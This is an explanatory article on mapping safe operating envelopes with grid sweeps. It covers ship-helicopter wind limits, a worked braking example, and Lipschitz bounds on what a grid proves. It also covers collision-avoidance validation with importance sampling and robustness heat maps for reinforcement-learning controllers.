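# Mapping a safe operating envelope by grid sweeps, and why the cost explodes with more parameters

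## What an operating envelope is, and what it costs to map one on a grid

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system does its job acceptably. The idea applies wherever a fixed rule chooses a system's actions, such as in an autopilot, an emergency brake, or a neural network that makes a robot walk. Designers build the rule for one set of conditions and must then find out how far the friction, mass, wind or sensor noise can shift before it stops working. The most direct way is a grid sweep. Designers choose a few values for each of these quantities, run the unchanged rule at every combination, and mark the combinations at which it still does well enough. The result is easy to read and needs little theory, but each added quantity multiplies the number of combinations by the number of values chosen for it.

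Navies use an operating envelope called the ship-helicopter operating limit to decide when a helicopter may land on a ship. It is a polar chart in which the angle shows the wind's direction relative to the ship and the distance from the centre shows its speed. A closed line surrounds the winds in which a given type of helicopter may land on a given class of ship. *A Virtual Engineering Approach to the Ship-Helicopter Dynamic Interface*, by Owen, White and colleagues, reproduces an example chart with a limit of 50 knots for a headwind. The limit falls to about 20 to 30 knots for oblique winds, which shed turbulence from the ship's superstructure and use up the helicopter's control authority. It is also lower for winds from astern, because they push the helicopter towards the hangar and make its tail rotor less effective.

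Test pilots supply the points for this chart. During trials at sea, they land in many different winds and rate each landing from 1 to 5 on the Deck Interface Pilot Effort Scale. A rating of 3 or less means that pilots can repeat the landing precisely and safely, while a 4 or 5 puts that wind outside the envelope. British rules add limits that can be checked with instruments. According to Dadswell, Fernandez and colleagues in *A Digital Approach to Ship-Helicopter Operations Clearance*, the landing must stay within the torque limits and leave at least 10 per cent of the yaw control range in reserve in steady conditions and 5 per cent during transients.

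Such trials are expensive, and the crew can test only the winds that the weather brings. The chart leaves out any wind they don't meet, even if landing in it would be safe. Airbus' *VSR700 tested at sea in full operational configuration* (2023) reports that the company's unmanned helicopter made 80 automatic take-offs and landings off the coast of Brittany, some in winds above 40 knots. In a flight simulator at the University of Liverpool, pilots can step through the winds in increments of 15 degrees and 5 knots. Covering a full circle from 20 to 50 knots would take 168 piloted landings. Owen and colleagues use the simulator results to decide where trials at sea should concentrate, but consider them too weakly validated to replace those trials.

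An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to give a rating, so Page, Dadswell and colleagues (2021) used computed scores instead in *Towards the Determination of Safe Operating Envelopes for Autonomous UAS*. They simulated a helicopter of about 5 kilograms flying itself to an inspection point beside the leg of an oil rig. A flight succeeded if the controls kept a reserve (15 per cent in the main setting), the aircraft held its commanded speed and heading closely enough, and it stayed near its planned path (within 3 metres). They tested every combination of 40 wind speeds, one knot apart, and 72 wind directions, five degrees apart. Flying each of these 2,880 conditions with four pairs of start and inspection points took 11,520 simulated flights. A desktop computer took about 4 seconds per flight, or 12 hours and 48 minutes in all.

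For one of the four missions, the limit was about 7 knots for wind from 30 degrees, where the controls ran short of reserve. It was about 6 knots for wind from 50 degrees, where the helicopter strayed from its path, and about 8 knots for wind from 330 degrees, where it tracked speed and heading poorly. So the chart can show a designer which subsystem sets the limit in each direction, which the navy's line does not show directly. The numbers are less reliable, because the simulated wind was steady, unlike wind around an oil rig, and nobody had yet checked the results against real flights.

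### The terms and the procedure

The *policy* is the rule, learned or designed, that chooses a system's actions. Flight control engineers call it a control law. In the oil-rig study, it consists of the route planner, the guidance and the controller together. An *environment parameter* is a quantity that describes the operating conditions and stays fixed during a run, like wind speed or wind direction in that study. Gusts would need further parameters, such as turbulence strength. A parameter's *levels* are the values at which a sweep tests it; wind direction has 72 in the study. The *acceptance criterion* is the test that a run, or a set of runs, must pass. The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions where the policy meets this criterion, and the *failure region* is all the other conditions. The *boundary* is the surface between them, which is a line on a two-parameter chart.

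A grid sweep then goes as follows.

1. Choose the environment parameters and hold everything else at stated values.
2. Give each parameter a range and a set of levels. The range should extend into conditions where the policy probably fails, because a sweep in which every run passes has found no boundary.
3. State the acceptance criterion.
4. Freeze the policy and run it at every combination of levels, once or repeatedly. Where failures are rare, a single point can need thousands of runs.
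5. Mark each point as a pass or a fail and read off the region.

The first step takes the most judgement. The navy's chart has two axes, but Dadswell and colleagues note that it holds only for stated deck attitudes, helicopter masses and visibility. Because these are also environment parameters, the chart is one slice through a larger envelope, and a heavier helicopter needs another slice.

The envelope depends on the pass criterion as much as on the policy. Page and colleagues tried five settings for each of their tolerances, and in general a stricter tolerance gave a smaller envelope. Small changes in the speed and heading tolerances moved the envelope's boundary a good deal, so the choice of those two numbers largely determines the envelope. Testing each setting did not require new flights. Re-marking the stored results took 11 minutes per setting, compared with nearly 13 hours for the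 flights, so it is worth keeping the measurements from a sweep as well as the pass-or-fail verdicts.

Freezing the policy matters because an envelope describes one version of the software. If an engineer retunes the controller halfway through the sweep, the chart mixes results from two policies, and the results for one can't be relied on to predict how the other behaves.

Drawing the envelope from the grid results also requires a decision about which passing points to include. In some wind directions, the simulated helicopter failed at one wind speed and passed again at a higher one. Page and colleagues discarded these later passes and kept only the unbroken run of successes starting from zero wind, because no operation should depend on the wind staying strong. The published envelope is therefore smaller than the set of points that passed.

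A map of the operating envelope differs from an average score, which is a more common way to grade a policy. The 2022 textbook chapter *Policy Validation* defines a performance metric as an expectation. Each run gets a number, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the metric is the average of that number over the runs the policy is likely to produce. Suppose an emergency brake works only on roads with a friction coefficient above 0.6, and 97 roads in 100 are above 0.6. The average success rate is 97 per cent. The map shows that every failure is on the slippery roads, so the operator knows when not to drive. If winter makes 40 roads in 100 slippery, the average falls to 60 per cent, but the map doesn't change. An average can also hide a short bad stretch within a long flight, so Page and colleagues scored each segment between waypoints separately and judged the flight by its worst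 segment.

### A braking example

Here is a case small enough to solve exactly. A vehicle travels at speed v when an obstacle appears at a distance D, the gap. The policy is to brake fully after a reaction time t. On a road with friction coefficient μ, and with g = 9.81 m/s² for gravity, the vehicle stops in time if

v·t + v²/(2·μ·g) ≤ D.

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act and the second is the braking distance. With v = 20 m/s, t = 0.5 s and D = 50 m, the first term is 10 metres, which leaves 40 for braking. The condition becomes 20.4/μ ≤ 40, so the true limit is μ = 0.51.

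Without the formula, we can estimate the limit by sweeping μ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. At 0.5 the vehicle needs 50.8 metres and fails by less than a metre. At 0.6 it needs 44.0 metres and passes. The ten runs place the limit somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6. A cautious envelope would include only values of 0.6 and above, which leaves out usable conditions between 0.51 and 0.6. Steps of 0.01 would narrow the interval to between 0.50 and 0.51, but would take 91 runs.

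If the gap also varies, the boundary becomes a curve, μ = 20.4/(D − 10). A gap of 40 metres needs friction of at least 0.68, while a gap of 60 metres needs only 0.41. The two parameters *interact*, which means that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Widening the gap from 50 to 60 metres prevents a collision at μ = 0.5, but at μ = 0.2 the vehicle hits the obstacle at either distance.

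Engineers test combinations of parameters because the parameters can interact. At μ = 0.7 and D = 50 m, the vehicle stops comfortably. It still stops if only the friction drops to 0.6, and if only the gap shrinks to 40 m, it stops with 0.9 m to spare. With both changes, it needs 44 m to stop but has only 40 m, and an engineer who varied one parameter at a time would miss this crash.

### The cost

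With the same number of levels for each of d parameters,

number of runs = (levels per parameter)^d × runs per point.

With ten levels per parameter and one 10-second run per grid point, a sweep of two parameters needs 100 runs and takes about 17 minutes. Four parameters take about 28 hours, six take 116 days, and eight take 32 years. Halving the grid spacing doubles the levels on every axis, which multiplies the number of runs by 4 for two parameters and by 256 for eight.

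More computers speed up the sweep by a fixed factor, and a few more parameters cancel the gain. With ten levels per parameter, a thousand machines working in parallel make up for three additional parameters. The runs may also differ in how much computation they need. In the Liverpool ship simulations, each new wind direction needs its own computation of the airflow over the ship, but the researchers can get a new wind speed by scaling an airflow they already have. Adding a wind direction therefore takes more computation than adding a wind speed, a difference the formula doesn't include.

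A more promising way to save time is to skip unnecessary runs. Page and colleagues describe their own method as "brute force". Many of their flights took place in winds far outside the envelope or comfortably inside it, and only those near the edge helped locate it, so they propose a search that looks only for the edge. This works well for a single parameter if failure and success each occupy one unbroken stretch. Four runs, each halving the remaining interval, can then locate the change among ten levels. With eight parameters, however, the boundary is a seven-dimensional surface. Searching along one axis for every combination of the other seven takes four runs on each of ten million lines, which would still take about 13 years, down from 32. The results may also not form unbroken stretches, as happened with the oil-rig helicopter in wind directions where passes reappeared beyond a gap.

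*Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) shows how these numbers affect practice in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Xu, Ma and Li trained policies for simulated walking robots and then changed the robots' physical properties. For one property, they tested ten values, from 0.2 to 2 times the default, with 20 runs at each. For pairs of properties, they again tested a grid and could print the results as a coloured map. Then they varied seven properties. Testing ten values of each would have taken ten million combinations and 200 million runs for every policy. Instead, they drew 1,000 combinations at random and reported the average reward and its spread. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the best method averaged 1,038 with a spread of 693. Such a wide spread suggests that the hopper did well in some conditions and badly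 in others, but the table doesn't show which.

### What a grid proves between its points

Even a complete grid tests only isolated points, while the envelope also covers every condition between them. Flight testers rely on an assumption to cover those untested conditions. In *Flight Envelope Opening of a VTOL UAS*, Mesnil and Varra (2025), who worked on the Airbus drone, explain that for piloted helicopters, small steps in a parameter are assumed to lead to proportionate changes in how close the aircraft is to its limits, so the crew can advance step by step and retreat to conditions already tested.

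Stating the assumption precisely lets us work out how fine a grid has to be. Each run produces a score and meets the criterion if that score reaches a threshold. The run's margin, m, is the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. We scale the range of every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so the conditions under test fill a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions. We then assume that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance in this cube. Such a score is called Lipschitz continuous, with Lipschitz constant L.

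If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can drop by at most L·r at a distance r from a tested point. So if the tested point passes the threshold by a margin m, the score cannot fall below the threshold anywhere in the ball of radius m/L around that point.

The balls must cover the cube. Divide each axis into n equal parts and test the centre of every cell. The places farthest from a tested point are the corners of its cell, at a distance of √d/(2n). The ball reaches them if √d/(2n) ≤ m/L, which gives

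n ≥ L·√d/(2m).

In an easy case, L = 1 and m = 0.1, so moving a parameter across its entire range changes the score by at most 1, and every point passes with a margin of 0.1.

| Parameters (d) | Levels per axis (n) | Points on the grid | Time at 10 s per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 6 | 13 | 4.8 million | 1.5 years |
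| 8 | 15 | 2.6 billion | 812 years |

The number of levels needed per axis now also grows with d, because a cell's corners get farther from its centre as dimensions are added. In this case, ten levels per axis are enough for four parameters but too few for six.

Arranging the points more efficiently would reduce the number of runs, but only up to a limit. In eight dimensions a ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so covering the cube takes at least 25 million of them, however they are placed. That is a hundred times fewer points than the grid needs, but running them would still take nearly eight years. The number of runs is so large mainly because we demand a guarantee for every condition in the cube, and using a grid increases it further.

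No grid can clear the envelope right up to its boundary, because the margin falls to zero there and the balls shrink with it. With n chosen as above, every condition whose true margin is at least 2m lies in a cleared cell. Where the margin is smaller, some cells stay undecided even though the policy would pass in them.

The weakness of the argument is that hardly anyone knows L. It can be calculated in the braking example, where the score is the distance left over when the vehicle stops. The score's rate of change with friction is 20.4/μ², which is about 82 metres per unit of μ at μ = 0.5 and about 2,040 at μ = 0.1. An engineer who uses 82 for L learns a lot from two runs. The pass at 0.6, with 6 metres to spare, shows that everything down to 0.527 is safe, and the failure at 0.5, by 0.8 metres, rules out everything up to 0.509. This leaves a narrow gap that contains the true limit of 0.51.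 But L has to hold across the whole range under test. If that range starts at 0.1, L is 2,040, which makes the guarantee almost worthless even at higher friction, where the same pass covers a stretch of only 0.003.

The steepest change between neighbouring points in the sweep gives only a lower bound on L, so it can't replace a formula in the argument, which needs an upper bound. This estimate misses any narrow pocket of failure that lies entirely between grid points.

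Some scores have no finite L because they jump. Two of the three scores in the oil-rig study are defined to jump. The control score goes straight to complete failure when a control reaches the end of its travel, and the tracking score jumps when the aircraft becomes unstable. The route planner can also cause jumps. A slight shift in the wind can make it choose a different route around the rig's legs, with more crosswind, and the new route may fail where the old one passed.

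A crew can also lose control of an aircraft while the score they are monitoring changes smoothly. Mesnil and Varra describe a test in which a drone flew at an angle to its heading while its speed rose from 20 to 25 knots. The tail rotor command was at about 70 per cent of its travel, which by the usual measure left a good margin. Five seconds after the new speed had settled, the drone lost control of its heading and swung by as much as 150 degrees. The command had enough travel left, but it was already moving as fast as the system allowed. The crew had proceeded in small steps, as the method prescribes, but the margin they were monitoring was unrelated to this failure.

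A bare pass or fail is even less useful. If a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, two conditions on either side of the boundary differ by 1 however close together they are, so the change per unit of distance grows without limit as they approach each other. No L exists unless every condition passes or every condition fails. A chart of green and grey dots therefore can't be used to prove anything about the space between the dots. If the engineer has kept the scores, they at least provide a margin to work with.

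Xu and colleagues call the continuity assumption the "Performance Continuity Hypothesis". It assumes that, for a fixed policy, there is some L such that the expected rewards under two sets of physical properties differ by at most L times the distance between the sets. They use it to justify dividing each range into bins and treating all conditions in a bin as one during training. They call the assumption natural and do not estimate L. When they tried several bin widths on one walking robot, the widest gave worse policies. This fits the hypothesis, but it measures how well the training went, not how steeply the reward changes. That evidence may be enough for training, but one needs a value for L to declare a region safe.

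The hypothesis is most plausible for the quantity they chose, an expected reward. If the starting position varies at random from run to run, the share of successful runs can fall gradually across a boundary where each individual run flips from pass to fail. Averaging pass-or-fail results can therefore give a continuous measure, but it takes many runs at each grid point, which multiplies the total number of runs by the same factor.

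Two common ways to reduce the number of runs depend on the same assumption about how smoothly the outcome varies. A *surrogate model* is a fast statistical model, fitted to the runs already made, that predicts the outcome at untested conditions. Its predictions between the tested points are only as good as that assumption. *Worst-case search* uses optimisation to look for the parameter combination at which the policy does worst. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator. If it finds none, the policy has been shown to be safe only within the balls around the points tried, and the size of those balls depends on L.

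## An aircraft collision avoidance policy swept over one parameter

When two aircraft approach each other, their vertical movements are partly random, so unlike in the braking example, runs under the same conditions can end differently, some in a collision and others in a miss. The sweep therefore has to estimate the probability of a collision at every grid point. If the policy is good, that probability is small and takes many runs to measure.

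Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray work through such a case in *Policy Validation*, which is chapter 14 of their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022). An intruder flies head-on towards our aircraft at a constant closing speed. Every second, the policy issues no advisory, advises a climb at 5 m/s or advises a descent at 5 m/s. It chooses on the basis of the state, which consists of four quantities:

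- the relative altitude h, which is our altitude minus the intruder's;
- our vertical rate, ḣ;
- the previous advisory;
- the time to potential collision, t_col, which counts down to zero.

A collision occurs if the intruder is within 50 metres when t_col reaches zero. The book's companion page, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, gives the equations of motion. An advisory moves the vertical rate towards the advised value by at most 1 m/s each second. A random acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² is added, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

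The textbook's policy comes from dynamic programming, which starts at t_col = 0 and works backwards one second at a time. It assigns a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each change of advisory, and stores the action with the lowest expected penalty for every state. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, a real system built the same way to succeed the TCAS units that airliners carry today. Its vertical advisories depend on the same four quantities plus the intruder's vertical rate.

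### Varying the acceleration limit

The sweep varies one environment parameter, the limit on the aircraft's vertical acceleration when it follows an advisory. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray optimised the policy for a limit of 1 m/s², then evaluated that fixed policy at limits between 0 and 2 m/s².

A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose our aircraft is in level flight at the intruder's altitude, and leave out the random accelerations. With a limit of a, it takes 5/a seconds to reach the advised 5 m/s and covers 12.5/a metres in that time. It flies the rest of the 50 metres at 5 m/s, so for limits of 0.25 m/s² or more it needs

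10 + 2.5/a seconds

to get clear. That is 12.5 seconds at the design limit of 1 m/s², 12 seconds at 1.25 and 20 seconds at 0.25. A weaker aircraft loses far more time than a stronger one gains.

The textbook's maps show the same asymmetry. Each map uses colour to show the probability of a collision from starting states with t_col between 0 and 40 seconds and relative altitude between −200 and 200 metres. The maps cover limits of 0.25, 1.0 and 1.25 m/s², each at vertical rates of 0 and 5 m/s. At 0.25 the policy performs poorly in some states because the aircraft takes longer to reach the advised rate, while at 1.25 it is slightly safer than at 1.0. At all three limits, some collisions are unavoidable when t_col is small.

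The policy's timing probably makes the weak case worse. In a similar example, Katz and colleagues show that when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best policy delays its advisory until it becomes clear which will end up higher. Such a delay makes sense if 12.5 seconds are enough to get clear, but is dangerous if the aircraft needs 20.

A separate curve combines the starting states into one collision probability for each acceleration limit, plotted on a logarithmic axis from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. To get an operating envelope from this curve, someone must choose an acceptable probability. With one parameter, the envelope is a range of acceleration limits. The maps also show which encounters are dangerous, a detail the curve averages away.

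Drawing the maps for a model this small doesn't require simulation, because the backward calculation that produced the policy can also produce its collision probabilities. At t_col = 0 the probability is 1 within 50 metres and 0 elsewhere, and at each earlier second it is the average over the states that could come next. But this calculation needs a table of states, which is itself a grid and grows the same way as a grid of environment parameters. The designers of ACAS X keep the state small for that reason. A detailed flight simulator has far too many state variables for such a table, so engineers must estimate the probability from simulation runs.

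### The cost of a single grid point

The textbook's nominal test consists of 10,000 runs that start at t_col = 40 seconds, and three of them ended in a collision. The text gives the starting ranges as ±10 metres for relative altitude and ±200 m/s for vertical rate, but the two numbers appear to be swapped, because a later plot of starting states shows ±200 metres and ±10 m/s. The histogram of miss distances agrees with the plot. Its axis is marked only up to 1,000 metres, but at vertical rates of up to 200 m/s most of the aircraft would miss each other by several kilometres.

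Three collisions in 10,000 runs give an estimated probability of 0.0003. The usual measure of its uncertainty is the *standard error*, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual results and n is the number of runs. Here each result is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, σ is 0.0173, and the standard error is 0.000173. That looks small, but so is the quantity being measured. The *relative standard error* divides one by the other:

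relative standard error = σ/(p·√n) = √((1 − p)/(p·n)),

where p is the estimated probability. It comes to 0.578, or 58 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.00004 to 0.00064, and a negative probability is impossible. A Bayesian calculation, which *Policy Validation* suggests as an alternative, avoids this. If every probability is equally plausible beforehand, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.0009, so its upper end is eight times its lower end.

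For rare events, the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 collisions, or about 333,000 runs at a collision probability of 0.0003. If every grid point had this probability, ten acceleration limits would need 3.3 million runs. A second parameter with ten levels, such as the pilot's delay in responding (which TCAS assumes to be five seconds), would bring the total to 33 million. The number of runs per point in the cost formula has risen from 1 to 333,000, so at 10 seconds per run, the two-parameter sweep that took 17 minutes would take more than ten years.

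The safest points need the most simulation runs. At a limit of 0 m/s², the advisories have no effect, so whether the aircraft collide depends on chance. Over 40 seconds, the random accelerations shift the aircraft's altitude by about 200 metres (one standard deviation). With the corrected starting ranges, this gives a collision probability of about 0.11, which 800 runs can measure to within 10 per cent. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁴ to the same relative precision would take a million runs.

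A sweep that only has to mark each point as a pass or a fail can often stop much earlier. If the acceptance criterion is at most one collision in 1,000 encounters, a policy exactly at that limit would average ten collisions in 10,000 runs and would have three or fewer in only about one test in 100. The textbook's three collisions are therefore good evidence of a pass. They are weak evidence against a criterion of one in 2,000, because a policy exactly at that limit would have three or fewer in about one test in four. The points that need the most runs are those whose collision probability is close to the threshold, and these are also the points that locate the boundary.

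### Making the failures less rare

Engineers already avoid simulating uneventful flight. Jet transports have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues, so the developers of ACAS X tested it on simulated close encounters between aircraft. They drew these encounters from a statistical model fitted to nine months of radar tracks over the United States.

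*Importance sampling* goes further. It deliberately draws too many dangerous encounters and then corrects for having done so.

1. Write P for the true distribution of runs, and choose another distribution, P′, under which collisions are more common. P′ has to leave some chance for every run that P allows.
2. Draw n runs from P′ and record a 1 for each collision and a 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply each result by the weight P/P′, which is the run's probability under the true distribution divided by its probability under the one used.
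4. Average the weighted results.

The average is correct in expectation because multiplying by P′/P′ changes nothing. If f is the result of a run, the sum of f·P over all runs equals the sum of f·(P/P′)·P′, and step 4 estimates the second sum.

Suppose one encounter in 100 starts from a hard position, with a 3 per cent chance of collision, and the other 99 carry no risk. The overall probability of collision is 0.0003, as in the nominal test. If 99 per cent of the simulated runs start from hard positions, 10,000 runs contain about 297 collisions, compared with about three under direct sampling. Each collision is weighted by 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, so the weighted total is three and the estimate is still 0.0003. Its relative standard error is under 6 per cent. Direct sampling would need about a hundred times as many runs to reach the same precision.

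Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray tried importance sampling on a harder version of their problem, with encounters starting at t_col = 20 seconds. They used dynamic programming on a coarse version of the model to find the collision probability from each combination of altitude and vertical rate, then drew starting states in proportion to that probability. In 50,000 runs, importance sampling produced 939 collisions and direct sampling 246. Both methods ended at the same estimate, but importance sampling was close to it within the first 10,000 runs.

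The collision counts probably overstate the gain, because collisions from mild starting states have large weights, and a few of these can account for most of the error. Drawing starts exactly in proportion to their risk reduces the variance to roughly the direct-sampling variance multiplied by the share of starts that carry any risk. In the made-up case that share is one in 100, which explains the hundredfold saving. In the aircraft problem, random accelerations can cause a collision from many of the starts, so the saving should be smaller.

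### Why each level may need its own sampling distribution

A single sampling distribution is poorly suited to the whole sweep because the dangerous starts change with the environment parameter. With 20 seconds to go, an aircraft that can accelerate at 1 m/s² has time to spare, but one limited to 0.25 m/s² does not. A distribution built for the first aircraft rarely produces starts that are dangerous only for the second.

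Suppose that in the made-up case, lowering the acceleration limit causes one collision in 1,000 runs from the formerly safe starts, raising the true collision probability to about 0.0013. The old sampling distribution draws only 100 of its 10,000 runs from these starts. In nine tests out of ten, none of those 100 runs ends in a collision, and the estimate stays near 0.0003 with the same small standard error as before. In most of the remaining tests, one of them does, and its weight of 99 raises the estimate to about 0.01. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual test is badly wrong. Direct sampling would produce about 13 collisions in 10,000 runs and give a much closer estimate.

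In his lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, the statistician Art Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but "can also give infinite variance". One protection is to draw some runs from the true distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 10. Another is to rebuild the sampling distribution at each grid point, but this adds work, and dynamic programming can supply the distribution only for small models. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to long runs with large state spaces. They propose an algorithm that adapts the sampling distribution as it goes and lets it depend on the current state of the run.

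Kochenderfer's later textbook with Katz, Corso and Moss, *Algorithms for Validation*, covers estimating failure probabilities and two other approaches. Penguin Random House's description of the book lists these as falsification, which searches for any run that fails, and reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach. The abstract of *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk based on the book, describes applying these methods to two aircraft on a collision course, where errors in the observations mislead the controller. The talk estimates the failure probability with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates each run by making small random changes to the previous one, so it can keep producing failures once it has found some.

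Reachability analysis could in principle cover a whole range of acceleration limits in one calculation, with no gaps between grid points. But the result would provide little information about the textbook's aircraft, because the random accelerations can be twice as strong as the policy's own, and an unlucky sequence of them can cause a collision from most starting states. For example, if the aircraft is level and 200 metres above the intruder with 18 seconds left, the random accelerations can push it down to within 50 metres of the intruder even if the policy advises a climb throughout. The chance of this is less than one in a billion, but the calculation would still mark the starting state as unsafe.

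## Learned policies in simulation swept over two or three parameters

Reinforcement learning researchers run the same kind of sweep as the aircraft study, but usually over two parameters instead of one, such as a simulated robot's mass and the floor's friction. They train the policy at one setting and show its average reward at the others as a heat map, with one cell for each combination.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) drew such maps in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* to test a new training method. A second learned policy pushes the robot during training to make it fail, so the robot's own policy has to learn to cope. At the default mass and friction, the best one-legged hopper trained this way earned a reward of 3,590, and the best one trained without the pushes earned 3,614. The heat maps showed a difference that a test at the training setting alone would have missed,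 because the hoppers trained with pushes earned much more at most combinations of mass and friction.

In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) varied the same two parameters for the hopper, to avoid suspicion that they had picked parameters that suited their method. For a simulated arm, they varied joint damping and gear ratio. Their method leaves the trained neural networks unchanged and adds a planner that chooses each action by assuming the next few moments will go badly. The planner changes how the robot acts, so the maps compare two policies, both frozen. Reward fell less with the planner in every test, although too much pessimism made the hopper perform worse again. They ran each setting 100 times, 20 for each of five separately trained policies.

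Averaging over several trained policies is common, and it makes the map hard to use as an envelope. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) averages each cell over ten training runs that differ only in their random seed. If five of the ten hoppers walk at some friction and five fall over, the cell gets a middling colour that describes none of them. An operator will deploy one policy and needs the map for that one. Drawing a boundary on the map also requires an acceptance criterion, and a reward that mixes speed with energy use doesn't supply an obvious one.

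### Normal and extreme ranges: a study from 2018

An early study did use a pass-or-fail criterion. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted a run of the hopper as a success if it walked 20 metres, and a run of the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving left and right, if the pole stayed up for 195 of 200 time steps. They tested six simulated systems with two or three parameters each. Every system came in a default version, a version with parameters drawn at random from a normal range, and a version with parameters drawn from an extreme range on either side of it. These were the hopper's ranges:

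| Parameter | Default | Normal range | Extreme range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (multiplies the joint forces) | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 and 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 and 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 and 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues trained on each version and tested on each version, with 1,000 episodes per test. For hoppers trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, the success rate was 86 per cent when both training and testing used the default version and 40 per cent when both used the normal range. The combined success rate on the three tests outside the training range was 10 per cent. The cart-pole was much easier. With A2C, another standard algorithm, its success rate was 100 per cent on the normal range and 94 per cent on the combined measure. Averaged over all six systems, PPO's success rate was 78 per cent on the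 default version, 71 per cent on the normal range and 48 per cent on the combined measure.

The main finding at the time was that these standard algorithms, when trained on varied conditions, mostly did better than two methods designed for the purpose. One of those methods, EPOpt, concentrates training on the worst-scoring episodes. It raised PPO's averages to 85, 85 and 59 per cent, but the combination of EPOpt and A2C mostly failed to learn.

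The drop in success towards the extremes is expected, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the normal range and fail in the extreme one. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how they set up the test.

The extreme version draws every parameter from its extreme range at once, so it never tests the hopper with unusual friction and an otherwise normal body. In the box that spans all the hopper's ranges, the normal conditions fill about 11 per cent of the volume and the extreme ones about 14 per cent. The other three quarters, where one or two parameters are extreme and the rest are normal, went untested. With the same 1,000 episodes, a grid with ten levels per parameter would have covered the whole box with one run per point. One run is a noisy measurement, but the grid would have shown where in the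 box the failures occurred.

### Five controllers on a cart-pole

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) compared five learned controllers on a cart-pole. She varied the size of disturbances while keeping the cart's mass and the pole's length fixed. She applied the disturbances as forces on the pole, errors in the motor's force and errors in the sensor readings, using several shapes such as random noise, a sudden lasting step and a brief impulse. At each level, she averaged 25 runs from the same starting position.

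The sweep left out one controller because it did badly even without disturbances. Its safety layer, which corrects dangerous actions, can enforce only one limit at a time, and this cart-pole had two, on the pole's angle and the cart's position. Of the other four, plain PPO did best overall. With a lasting error in the motor's force, its reward held up until the error exceeded 5 newtons, a much higher threshold than for the others. The method of Pinto and colleagues had no clear advantage under random forces on the pole. Both the robot and the parameters differed from theirs, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it suggests that a policy's robustness to mass and friction is weak evidence about its robustness to anything else.

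The scores were also misleading in places. Glossop averaged the reward over the length of each run, and a run ends when the controller fails. For large steps in the motor's force and the sensor readings, the SAC controller scored slightly above the others because it failed quickly. A sweep that recorded only whether the pole was still up at the end would have ranked it correctly.

### A frozen policy or a retrained one

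In her last experiment, Glossop trained policies at different noise levels, tested each at different noise levels, and plotted the results as heat maps. Only the test axis is a sweep in the sense used so far, because each step along the training axis uses a newly trained policy. Policies trained without noise generally performed best, even in noisy tests, and training for up to two million steps didn't change that.

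*Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, December 2025) is easy to misread for the same reason. It halves or doubles gravity, the cart's mass or the pole's mass in two pole-balancing tasks, and trains every algorithm from scratch ten times in each altered version. The paper presents the results as robustness to changes in the environment, but its plots show reward against training progress within each version. All the algorithms still learned fairly well, and the new one matched or beat most of its rivals.

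The experiment tests whether an algorithm tuned for the standard cart-pole can still learn when the physics changes. That is useful to an engineer who can measure the new conditions and retrain. It provides no evidence on whether a controller trained with the standard pole can balance one twice as heavy, which is what an operating envelope should show. In the aircraft example, a policy re-optimised for the weak aircraft would probably have avoided some of the frozen policy's collisions.

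Retraining also takes far more simulation steps per cell than testing. Glossop's controllers trained for a million time steps, while 25 test runs of up to 250 steps each take at most 6,250. Eshwar and colleagues changed one quantity at a time, so their results can't show how the quantities interact either.

### What a two-parameter map leaves out

A heat map of mass and friction holds every other parameter at its nominal value, so the simulated robot has fresh motors, accurate sensors and no delay between a command and its effect. In *RoboAda* (2026), a frozen policy for a robot arm planned the right route but ran out of time when one joint had only 80 per cent of its torque. The arm looked no different before it moved. A sweep over mass and friction would miss this failure because it doesn't vary joint torque.

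Mapping every pair of parameters is feasible. Seven parameters make 21 pairs, which need 2,100 points at ten levels per parameter, instead of ten million for the full grid. But pair maps only find failures that need at most two parameters to change from their baseline values. In the braking example, the vehicle travels at 20 m/s with a baseline friction of 0.8, a gap of 50 metres and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. If friction drops to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 45 metres and the reaction time grows to 0.75 seconds, the vehicle needs 49 metres to stop but has only 45. It stops in time with any two of these changes, so all three pair maps would show safe braking at these values.

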